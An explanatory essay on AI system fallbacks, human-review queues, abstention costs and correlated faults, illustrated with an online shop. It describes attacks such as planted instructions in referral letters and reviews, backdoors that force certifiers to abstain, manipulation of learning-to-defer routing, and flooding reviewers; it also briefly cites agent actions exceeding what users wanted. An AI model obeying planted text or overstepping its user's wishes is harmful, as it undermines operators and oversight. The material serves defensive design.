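When the assistant withholds a note, a researcher may have to wait a day for it. A doctor treating the patient can't wait that long but doesn't need a redacted copy, so the assistant can direct the doctor to the original record, where the hospital's usual access rules apply. This keeps the information available in an emergency without creating an exception that the researcher could use.

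### Filters for known text

A filter for known text compares a model's reply with a collection of published works and blocks or flags a match. Microsoft offers one for text such as song lyrics, recipes and articles, and another for code from public repositories. The code filter can also label matches without blocking them, and Microsoft advises developers who use this mode to display the source link.

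These filters can recognise only text in their collections. In the ChatGPT study, the researchers also searched the web by hand for 494 of the model's outputs and found 150 of them online. Only 70 of those 150 had matched text in the researchers' nine-terabyte collection, so a filter with the same collection would have missed more than half. Small changes in wording can also hide a copy, and a licence or a standard legal clause can trigger a false alarm.

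A filter for published text can't recognise a private medical note either. If the hospital fine-tunes a model on its notes, the model may memorise some of them, and redacting later prompts won't remove those notes from the model. The hospital should redact the notes before training and exclude any whose redaction failed.

### Marking copied text as untrusted

If the step that summarises a referral letter fails and the system copies the letter word for word instead, the assistant receives in full any instructions planted in it. The software should label all text from outside with its source and whether each required change succeeded. The label should stay with the text when another step copies or shortens it.

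The software that controls the tools must also check the label, because a label alone does not stop a model from following instructions in the text. For example, the software can block the assistant from sending messages or changing records while it is working with an outside letter. The label should be stored separately from the text so that an attacker can't write a false one into the letter.

Software can't label memorised text this way, because it appears in the model's reply with no record of its source. The shop should treat a phone number or web address in a reply as unverified until it matches one in the shop's records. If it doesn't match, the software can replace it with the shop's published contact details.

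## Sending cases to people without overloading them

When neither the software nor a fallback model can settle a case, most systems pass it to a person. A person can phone the customer, look at a photo of a damaged product or notice that a story makes no sense. But a reviewer handles one case at a time, and a company can't hire more reviewers in the few minutes it takes to add servers.

Suppose the online shop's assistant sends 100 of its 10,000 daily messages to the clerk. The clerk spends three minutes on each case and can handle 140 in a seven-hour day. If someone provokes another 100 cases a day, the clerk falls 60 cases further behind every day and has 300 unanswered cases after a five-day week.

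Waits grow long before the clerk runs out of time. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and handling times vary at random, the average wait before the clerk opens a case is:

handling time × arrivals ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Customers wait 7.5 minutes on average when 100 cases arrive a day and 39 minutes when 130 arrive, although the clerk can still finish every case.

### The cost of abstaining

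A model abstains when it hands a case to something else instead of answering. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) showed that an attacker can deliberately make a model abstain. The paper studied certifiers, programs that try to prove that small changes to an input, such as slightly different pixels, could not have changed the model's answer. If the proof fails, someone may have tampered with the input, so the system abstains and uses its fallback.

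The researchers built image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an image contains a certain mark. This backdoor made the certifier's proof fail, whereas most backdoors make a model give a wrong answer. The attacker could be a dishonest supplier who trains the model, or someone who slips tampered images into the training data. The models passed ordinary tests because those tests contain no marked images.

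On handwritten digits, the share of marked images that the system could certify fell by up to 95 percentage points when the attacker controlled training, and by about 85 points when the attacker only tampered with 1% of the data. On traffic signs, the share fell from 83% to 41% in the models trained to be easiest to certify, so the system would have abstained on 59% of marked images instead of 17%.

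Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences. Two detected nothing, because they are designed to detect models that favour one wrong answer. After the third, which removes inactive parts of the network, the certifier could still certify only 38% of marked images, compared with 91% of normal ones. Controlling where models and training data come from is better protection.

The networks were small, and certifiers work poorly on large ones, so these percentages reveal little about language models. The analysis of what happens after a model abstains applies much more widely. If *a* is the share of cases on which the model abstains, the average usefulness of the system's answers is:

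(1 − a) × u_model + a × u_fallback

Here u_model and u_fallback are the average usefulness of each one's answers. The average cost of a case is:

c_model + a × c_fallback

Every case incurs the model's cost, c_model, because the model always runs first. If the model abstains, the case also incurs the fallback's cost, c_fallback.

Suppose the model scores 0.95 for usefulness and a simpler fallback scores 0.60. If the model goes from abstaining on 2% of cases to 40%, average usefulness falls from 0.943 to 0.81. If the fallback is instead a person who costs 200 cents a case, and the model costs 1 cent, the same increase in abstentions raises the average cost from 5 to 81 cents a case.

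An attacker who controls only some of the cases can still do a lot of damage. Suppose the attacker sends 10% of the cases and makes the model abstain on 95% of them, while it still abstains on 2% of the rest. The overall abstention rate rises to 11.3%. With the simpler fallback, average usefulness drops only to 0.91, which a team might not notice. With human reviewers, the workload rises more than fivefold and the average cost reaches about 24 cents. A team should therefore monitor how many cases it sends to people as well as the quality of the answers.

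The formulas treat the fallback's quality and cost as fixed. Human reviewers get slower or less careful as the queue grows, so the real losses can be larger.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. For the shop, that would mean 500 hours of review a day, or about 71 clerks. A shop that can't afford this has to limit how many cases reach the clerk and decide in advance what happens to the rest.

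### Systems that learn when to ask an expert

Some systems use learning to defer, which means they learn from examples which cases to hand over. For each case, a deferral rule compares the expected loss from letting the model answer with the expected loss from asking each available expert, counting likely mistakes and any fee. It then picks the option with the lowest expected loss.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, found that small changes to an input could alter which expert the system sends it to. An attacker could use this to send cases to an unsuitable expert, overload one expert, or steer paid work to an accomplice. In a test with photographs in 100 categories and three simulated experts, an attack cut the system's accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%. An attack that steered cases to the weakest expert cut it to 13.4%.

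The proposed defense is to train the rule on the most harmful small change to each example. With this training, accuracy was 49.8% and 64.8% under the same two attacks, but accuracy without an attack fell to 67.0%. The loss was much smaller in a test on finding objects in pictures, where the score without an attack fell from 44.4 to 43.9 and the score under attack rose from 9.7 to 39.0.

Finding the best rule directly would take too much computation, so the method minimises a smoother substitute for the real loss. Montreuil and colleagues proved that a rule that nearly minimises the substitute also nearly minimises the real loss, even under the worst small changes to the input.

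That guarantee covers only changes below a set size, which is easy to define for pixels but not for the wording of a refund request. It also assumes that the changes do not affect the experts' answers. Most importantly for a shop with one clerk, it does not limit how many cases reach an expert. Someone who submits a thousand difficult cases can fill an expert's week even if the rule routes every case correctly.

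Later research has not clearly closed this gap. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) sets a budget for consulting experts, but only while the deferral rule is being learned. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists robustness to attack as one of several recent extensions of the field. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) cites a follow-up on systems that learn the answers and the deferral rule together, and separate research on controlling each expert's workload. Even a rule that distributes ordinary cases well may overload someone when an attacker changes the mix of cases, so the live system needs its own limit on each person's workload.

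### When people approve almost everything

A reviewer who answers in time may still not look closely. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these requests. It also described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

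A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers who did not know what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Shorter shifts might help, but even fresh reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands.

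Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937.

The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in auto mode. The classifier also did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

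People also turn off permission requests when they get too many. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. A user can answer a request with "don't ask again", which may turn one hurried approval into a permanent rule. Anthropic limits this by offering the option only when the request can show everything the rule would allow. In the shop, the clerk's approval should cover only one refund.

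Approval fatigue also made the Claude Code flaw that turned some denials into approval requests more serious, since people approve nearly all such requests.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Many of those rejections were probably about preferences rather than safety, but they show that people read some requests. The shop could show the clerk one summary of a complicated return instead of asking for six separate approvals.

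Auto mode's design could also help the clerk. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower check then reviews only those. In Anthropic's tests, adding the slower check cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real unwanted actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The shop could let a second check clear flagged small refunds and send every flagged large refund to the clerk.

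The classifier also doesn't see the agent's explanations of its own actions, so those explanations can't influence whether it approves them. The clerk's screen could similarly show the order record and the amount first, with the customer's story and the assistant's summary below, both marked as unverified.

### When nobody is there to answer

If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user should then see what the classifier blocked and why, because otherwise they would judge the next action with less information than the software had.

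If Claude Code is running unattended, for example as an overnight job, it ends the process when it reaches the same limit. Anthropic also describes a setting that turns every request for approval into a denial. Both approaches fail closed, but ending a process can leave work half finished, so a long job should save its progress as it goes.

The shop's original rule failed open because it approved any refund request the clerk hadn't answered within a day. Under the corrected rule, requests stay pending overnight and at weekends.

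### The San Francisco blackout

A queue can overflow without an attacker. On 20 December 2025, a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

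Waymo (2026) told California's regulator in a filing that its cars wait until an assistant answers. The cars had few problems in the first hours of the power cut. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog.

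The stops still did harm. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. At least 63 times, someone had to retrieve a car manually. Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency personnel once spent 53 minutes on hold.

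Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is enough when few cars need help at once. But if 800 cars needed help at the same moment, and the 70 assistants spent 30 seconds on each request, the last cars would wait about six minutes.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and was still adapting them to its larger fleet. A rule that sends 1% of cases to a person can work for years and then fail because traffic has grown, so the team should recalculate the workload whenever traffic increases.

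Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that the cars there ask less often. One decision by a person can then replace hundreds of nearly identical questions. The shop could also make one decision for all the affected customers if 80 of them reported the same faulty batch of kettles. A shared decision needs stronger protection than an individual one, because a false report of a blackout or faulty batch would affect every case the decision covers.

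The blackout also shows that stopping is not always safe. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, distinguishes between cars that keep moving safely or reach a low-risk state while they wait for help and cars that simply pause. A car that pauses in an intersection to wait for permission blocks the road. The safe default is for the car to pull over where it can, before it gets stuck.

### Limits, priorities and reserved time

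The shop can limit how many open cases each account may have, say to three, so that one customer can't take up the clerk's whole day. Someone with 50 accounts could still open 150 cases, which is more than the clerk can handle. Accounts that have never completed an order should therefore also share a limit, such as 20 open cases. The shop should also count cases by source document, as it does with refusals.

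Staff should handle cases in order of the harm that delay would cause. A customer who reports an electric shock from a kettle should come before one who wants a £900 refund. The refund can safely wait a day, although the clerk should spend longer on it because a mistake would be expensive. Waymo told city officials that it was creating a similar system for ranking operational problems.

Anyone can write "urgent" in a message, so the ranking should rely on facts in the shop's records where possible. For safety complaints, the shop may have to accept the customer's word, but it can limit how often one account jumps the queue. Less urgent cases need a maximum wait, or a steady stream of urgent ones could delay them forever.

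Reserving capacity protects the most important cases during a flood. The shop could keep 40 of the clerk's 140 daily places for safety complaints and established customers, so an attacker using new accounts could fill at most 100. When nobody needs the reserved time, the clerk can do other work that is easy to interrupt. Emergency contacts need separate staff as well as a separate phone number, because the event that fills the ordinary queue is likely to make emergency services call too.

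When the queue is full, the shop can limit the assistant to the same harmless actions as when a safety check is down, and give customers with pending refunds a realistic date for an answer. The shop should impose this limit before the clerk reaches 140 cases, perhaps at 120, so that the clerk has time for difficult cases and doesn't rush approvals at the end of the day.

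## Judging anomalies that occur together

Suppose during one customer's session, the shop's input check times out, the document reader fails to parse an uploaded receipt, and the model refuses to answer. Each fault is routine by itself, but together they could mean that someone is deliberately triggering the shop's fallback paths. The shop has to decide how seriously to take them.

### Three faults in one session

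Assume that 1% of ordinary sessions have a timeout, 0.5% have a parsing failure and 2% have a refusal. If the faults are independent, so that one makes the others no more or less likely, the chance of all three in one session is:

0.01 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.000001

That is one session in a million. It is tempting to conclude that a session with all three faults is almost certainly an attack. But one in a million is the chance that an innocent session shows the three faults, and the shop needs to know the chance that a session with the three faults is an attack. Bayes' rule connects the two:

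P(attack | faults) = P(faults | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(faults)

Here P(faults) covers every session with all three faults, whether innocent or not. If one session in 10,000 is an attack and 10% of attacks show all three faults, then ten million sessions would include 1,000 attacks, 100 of them with all three faults. About 10 innocent sessions would also show all three by chance. So 100 of the 110 sessions with all three faults, or about 91%, would be attacks.

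Suppose instead that the faults share innocent causes, and one innocent session in 10,000 shows all three. The same ten million sessions would then contain about 1,000 such innocent sessions, along with the same 100 attacks. The probability that a session with all three faults is an attack falls to 100 in 1,100, or about 9%.

The two calculations differ only in how often the faults coincide innocently. The other two numbers also affect the result, and the shop can only estimate them. If attacks were twice as common, the 9% would become about 17%. People usually know that such numbers are guesses. The one-in-a-million figure looks more reliable because it comes from measured rates, but it can be wrong by a factor of 100 if the faults are not independent. It is also the easiest of the three to check, because the shop has many records of ordinary sessions.

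### How innocent faults come to coincide

One fault can cause another. If a safety check runs out of time while writing its verdict, the gateway may receive half a word and record a parsing failure as well as a timeout. If the log also records which call led to each fault, the software can count the chain as one fault.

A single cause can produce all three. A badly scanned receipt might slow the check down, make the document reader fail and leave garbled text that the model declines to act on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a message in Telugu, an Indian language, written in another script. If the input classifier can't parse it, the output classifier can't either.

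Faults can also coincide because some sessions are more fault-prone than others. Imagine that 10% of the shop's sessions include an uploaded file, and that all three kinds occur only in those sessions. The faults must then occur in 10%, 5% and 20% of upload sessions to give the same overall rates. Even if they are independent within that group, one upload session in 1,000 has all three, which is one in 10,000 of all sessions. That alone lowers the probability of an attack from 91% to 9%.

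The problem may not be visible in the individual fault rates. If a brief overload affects one session in 5,000 and gives each fault an 80% chance of occurring, about half of the affected sessions will show all three faults, or roughly one session in 10,000 overall. But the overload adds less than 0.02 percentage points to each fault's rate, which is too little to notice on a graph.

### Programs that failed on the same tests

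Software engineers have tested the independence assumption directly. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program for the same task, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The method works best if the programs fail on different inputs.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two universities had written to the same specification. The programs were for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program ran on a million random tests. Six never failed, and even the worst passed 99% of the tests.

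If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times in the million tests. This happened 1,255 times. Three or more would have failed together less than once on average, but they did so 704 times. Multiplying individual failure rates to estimate how often faults coincide therefore becomes much less reliable as the number of coinciding faults grows.

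The programmers had not copied from each other, but some had made the same mistakes in geometry. For instance, some forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get them wrong.

Knight and Leveson also warned that their result came from one small application and did not show that N-version programming was useless. Some of its supporters criticised the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements.

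*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Of 69 programs, 48 passed an initial screening. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contained them. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

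### Common causes in power stations

Nuclear power stations have spare pumps, valves and generators in case one fails, but a single maintenance error can disable several at once. Engineers often model this with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables the others. If each of two pumps fails 1% of the time and the beta factor is 5%, a common cause disables both about 0.05% of the time, while independent failures would disable both only 0.01% of the time. So even when few of a pump's failures have a common cause, those few can account for most of the times that both pumps fail.

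Engineers estimate these shares from plant records. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) lists successive estimates for US nuclear plants. In groups of three similar components, the estimated share of failure events that disabled all three was 2.6% in records from 1980 to 1995 and 0.6% in records from 1991 to 2007. If each component fails 1% of the time, even the lower figure implies that all three fail together well over 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

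### Mistakes that language models share

Language models from different companies also tend to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so replacing the shop's models with better ones may not make their faults more independent.

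Voting among models helps less when they make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models writing code and found that voting among three programs gave only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

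These studies measured wrong answers rather than timeouts or refusals, so they don't show how often the shop's own faults coincide. In a closer comparison, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safety checks on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%, and the rules and one of the models both missed 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected under independence.

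If faults follow the same pattern as misses, simultaneous faults in a fixed rule and a language model are better evidence of an attack than simultaneous faults in two language models. This inference calls for caution because no attacker adapted to the checks in Yang's tests, and the rules and the models were only about halfway to independence on one set of actions that all the checks handled badly.

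*SAGE* (2026), a framework for safety checks on generative AI, lists shared models, machines, training data and policies as reasons that checks may fail together. It requires users to measure the effect of common causes instead of assuming there are none.

### Measuring the rate from past records

The shop can begin with pairs of faults, which occur often enough to reveal a problem early. Nogueira and colleagues give a simple formula for the number of times two independent faults should overlap:

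expected overlap = F₁ × F₂ ÷ T

F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of sessions with each fault, and T is the total number of sessions. At 2,500 sessions a day, the shop collects 300,000 in about four months. If 3,000 of them have timeouts and 1,500 have parsing failures, about 15 should have both by chance. The standard deviation, a measure of ordinary random variation, is just under 4. If the shop finds 60 sessions with both faults, the faults almost certainly share a cause.

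Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that knowing how often each pair of faults occurs together isn't enough to determine how often all three do. For example, if three faults each occur in half of all sessions and each pair occurs together in a quarter, all three could coincide in a quarter of sessions or never. Chen also found that all 67 models in one test failed together on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, while a statistical model built from pairwise data predicted 2.1%. The observed rate comes from only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

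The shop therefore has to count sessions with all three faults. If it finds 30 among the 300,000 that were not attacks, the rate is one in 10,000. Because 30 is a small count, the shop should also calculate a confidence interval, the range of rates that fit the data reasonably well. The 95% interval runs from about 20 to 43 sessions per 300,000. If the other assumptions hold, the probability of an attack is between 7% and 13%.

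If the shop found no such sessions in 300,000, that would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 100,000, at which the probability of an attack would be 50%. To confirm a rate of one in a million, the shop would need about three million sessions without a case, which would take more than three years, and it would probably have replaced its models by then. Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for life-critical software at extremely low failure rates.

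Past records may also contain attacks that nobody recognised. Counting them as innocent makes the next attack look more normal, while discarding every session just because it looks suspicious makes the innocent rate look too low. With only about 30 sessions to examine, staff can investigate each one and record its cause. They should keep uncertain cases separate and calculate the rate with and without them.

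The rate also depends on circumstances. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers AI systems that write and test software, recommends measuring shared failures separately for each kind of fault, because two components may fail together on one kind and independently on another. The shop could keep separate rates for sessions with and without uploads, and for busy and quiet hours. In the upload example, three faults in a session without an upload would be far more suspicious than three in a session with one. But narrow groups may contain too few events to be useful, in which case Ma and colleagues repeat earlier advice to merge similar groups.

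Overestimating common causes is a mistake too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has warned that uncertainty in its models can exaggerate the potential for common-cause failure. If the shop assumes that anomalies that occur together are always innocent, it will miss real attacks.

### What intrusion detection learned about alerts

Network security teams have long had more alerts than they can investigate. *APHRODITE*, a paper on reducing false alarms in intrusion detection, describes a detector that caught at least 65% of each type of attack in a 1998 test collection, while its false alarm rate stayed below 0.05%. Even at that rate, a million ordinary connections could produce nearly 500 false alarms. Because attacks are rare, the false alarms could still outnumber the correct ones, as with the detector for tampered router requests.

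Alert correlation systems group related alerts so that people can review them together. According to the survey *Alert Correlation Algorithms* (2018), these systems collect alerts from different detectors, remove false ones and look for larger attacks that no single alert reveals. Some use attack graphs, which link alerts when one attack step could prepare for another.

The shop could link its faults in the same way. An unreadable receipt followed by a timeout on the refund request that relies on it is a plausible sequence, unlike a timeout on a question about opening hours followed an hour later by a refusal on an unrelated topic. The shop would learn more from recording the order of the faults and the files or actions involved than from a count of three.

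Attackers can exploit weaknesses in correlation. In *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation*, Tedesco and Aickelin (2008) describe how a flood of alerts can fill an attack graph with irrelevant entries and make the real attack hard to see. They explored changes to the algorithms that reduce this effect. The shop can limit how many alerts it displays from one source and keep a count of the rest so that the flood remains visible.

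An attacker can also hide the link between faults. *APHRODITE* notes that one correlation technique fails when each step of an attack comes from a different source, so the shop should group faults by document, delivery address and payment card as well as by account. Shared details are only a clue, because members of one household often share an address and a card.

### The outages of November 2026

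A series of technology failures in November 2026 shows how readily people suspect a connection. In a report for the Associated Press, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe disruptions at seven large organisations in seven days:

- **11 November:** Microsoft's email and other workplace services failed worldwide.
- **13 November:** A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the US for more than four hours.
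- **16 November:** JPMorgan Chase had payment delays, and United Airlines delayed flights.
- **17 November:** Apple and Marriott had problems with online services, and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went offline.

Conspiracy theories about the cluster of outages spread on social media. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reported that the outages also set off a wave of panic buying. But the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

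The companies' explanations were mostly ordinary and different from each other. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI had not caused the outage. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

The outages did, however, share an indirect factor. AI tools had been finding many security flaws, so organisations were hurrying to install fixes, which can cause new faults. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA outage to fixes for flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Hurried patching can make outages more common everywhere without a single event causing them all. The shop should therefore record its own software updates and its suppliers' announcements alongside its alarms.

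A cluster also looks more remarkable to people who notice it afterwards. If the shop monitors 20 kinds of fault, there are 1,140 possible combinations of three. Even if each has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a session, about one session in 900 will show one of them. The shop should choose in advance which combinations would suggest an attack, such as those that leave a refund with fewer checks, and treat other coincidences as weaker evidence.

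An attack can still occur around the same time as a cluster of anomalies with innocent causes. Later in November, the Associated Press reported that attackers had breached an unclassified system at the CIA. Nothing in the report connects the breach to the outages, but staff who have just dismissed seven alarming events may be slower to investigate another.

### Choosing a response

The simplest policy is to score each fault alone. In the first example, about 3.5% of ordinary sessions, or 87 of the shop's 2,500 a day, have at least one of the three faults. If each one raises an alarm, staff will soon ignore the alarms. If the threshold is high enough to avoid this, a session with all three faults raises no alarm either. Some faults, such as a refund that goes out without a completed safety check, still need a response of their own.

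Another policy is to add the scores. Security tools often give rarer events higher scores, and one way to do this is to count powers of ten, so a rate of one in 100 scores 2. If a timeout has a 1% rate, a parsing failure 0.5% and a refusal 2%, their scores are 2, 2.3 and 1.7. The total is 6, which corresponds to a rate of one in a million. Adding these scores is the same as multiplying the rates, so it also assumes that the faults are independent. If the measured rate of all three faults occurring together is one in 10,000, the combined score should be 4. The shop can correct this by scoring each important combination from its measured rate instead of adding.

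A third policy is to tighten protection when faults occur together, without first deciding whether there has been an attack. The shop might hold refunds from that session until every check has finished, and meanwhile rerun the check with a longer time limit. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the drawbacks, such as slower refunds.

Take the 1,100 sessions from the earlier calculation, 100 of them attacks. Suppose that holding a refund prevents a £30 loss in each attack and costs £1 in goodwill for each innocent customer. Holding all the refunds saves £3,000 and costs £1,000. Closing the accounts might prevent the same losses, but if it costs £20 per innocent customer, the bill is £20,000. More generally, a response is worthwhile when the probability of an attack exceeds:

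cost to an innocent customer ÷ (cost to an innocent customer + loss prevented)

With these figures, the shop should hold refunds if the probability of an attack is above about 3%, and close accounts only if it is above 40%. At 9%, the shop should briefly delay the refund and leave the account open.

Tightening protection is usually the best of these policies because a mild response does not need an accurate probability. Holding the refunds would be right whether the probability was 9% or 91%. It would also affect few customers. At a rate of one in 10,000, the shop would see an innocent session of this kind about once every four days.

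### When tightening helps the attacker

The main objection is that an attacker could trigger the stricter mode on purpose. They might plant a review that causes all three faults in other customers' sessions, so that the shop holds those customers' refunds. This would disrupt the service even though the attacker stole nothing.

The shop can limit the damage by restricting the suspected source before restricting the customer. If the same planted review appears in several affected sessions, the assistant can exclude it, as it would after a provoked refusal, and run the checks again. If the faults disappear and the checks pass, the shop can release the refunds. This delays customers by a few minutes and forces the attacker to plant another document.

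A customer whose refund is on hold should still be able to take at least the harmless actions that the system allows when a safety check is down. Where waiting is dangerous, as in San Francisco's blackout, the system also needs a safe action to take while it waits.

Held refunds should go through an automatic recheck before they reach the clerk. Otherwise, an attacker who triggers the stricter mode 500 times a day could fill the clerk's queue. The shop should tighten protection for all customers only if faults affect many established accounts with nothing obvious in common, because an attacker can easily open new accounts.

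In the stricter mode, longer checks may cause more timeouts, and stricter rules may cause more refusals. If the software counts these as new signs of an attack, the restrictions may never end. It should not count faults that the stricter mode causes, and it should lift the restrictions when the checks pass or after a fixed time. If the time runs out before the checks pass, the refund itself should stay pending.

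These limits reduce the harm but don't remove it, since some innocent customers will still wait longer for their money. The shop has to count that delay against the policy. If attackers trigger it often, the shop may need a milder response or a faster recheck.

### Distinguishing an outage from a targeted attack

Three checks help to separate an outage from an attack, although each can mislead.

| What to check | Suggests an outage | Suggests targeting | What can mislead |
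|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across accounts | Many unrelated customers have faults | The faults affect a few accounts, or accounts that share a card or address | An attacker may use many accounts |
| Relation to load | Faults rise and fall with traffic | Faults continue at quiet times | An attacker may create the load or wait for a busy hour |
| Recurrence | Faults follow one server, supplier or software version | Faults follow one document or source | Many customers may upload the same faulty form |

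Suppose 40 sessions show all three faults in an hour. If the sessions come from 38 customers asking about different things, an outage is likely. If they come from three accounts, the shop should examine those accounts. If they come from 40 customers who all asked about the same kettle, the documents about that kettle are the obvious place to look.

To check the effect of load, the shop should compare the fault rate with earlier periods that had similar traffic. If 3% of requests normally fail at 2,000 requests an hour, and 12% fail tonight at the same level, traffic alone does not explain the increase, though a supplier's outage or a recent update might.

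The shop can use Bayes' rule again to weigh a sign. The 1,100 sessions with three faults include 100 attacks and 1,000 innocent sessions. If the faults recur with one document in 60% of the attacks and 3% of the innocent sessions, 60 attacks and 30 innocent sessions show this sign, so seeing it raises the probability of an attack from 9% to 67%. If the faults instead rise and fall with load in 10% of the attacks and 70% of the innocent sessions, 10 attacks and 700 innocent sessions show that sign, and seeing it lowers the probability to about 1%.

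The shop should not multiply the effects of several signs, because the signs overlap. Faults that follow one customer's document will usually come from one account too, so the second observation adds little. Treating the two as independent evidence would repeat the mistake in the one-in-a-million calculation. Until the shop has enough records to measure the signs' combined effect, it can rely on the most informative sign.

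If staff suspect that a document is the cause, they can run it at a quiet time through an isolated copy of the system that has no access to real refunds. If the same faults return, the document is probably causing them. Staff cannot tell from this test whether the file is malicious or just damaged, since both can produce identical faults. In either case, the assistant should stop using the document until someone has examined it.

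## Testing the fallback paths

Fallback code often runs for the first time during a real failure. Developers run the normal path every day by using the product, but they rarely see a fallback unless they make a network connection or another company's service fail at the right moment. Tests that cause these failures can pass one day and fail the next on the same code, because they depend on conditions outside the program.

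In *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries*, Lima, Rocha and colleagues (2021) found that the tests for 27 long-established Java libraries covered significantly less of the code that raises and catches errors than of the code overall. The tests caught 68% of the 12,331 artificial faults that the researchers planted in the error handling. Ordinary business software may do worse, since Lima and colleagues cite a survey of developers in which about 70% of companies did not test error handling.

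Tests of AI agents have a similar gap. Of the six earlier agent benchmarks that *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares, five inject no faults and one does so only partially. A high score on most of them therefore shows how an agent performs when all its tools work.

### Small mistakes behind large failures

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) provides the best-known evidence that this neglect matters. It examined a random sample of 198 serious failures that users reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access.

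In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected and signalled an error that need not have been fatal, but then handled it badly. Only 25% of the other failures involved bad error handling.

Simple tests or reviews could have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35% of the failures, the error-handling code shut everything down over a minor error, contained a note from the developer to finish it later, or did nothing except perhaps write a log entry. In another 23%, the code was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the fault.

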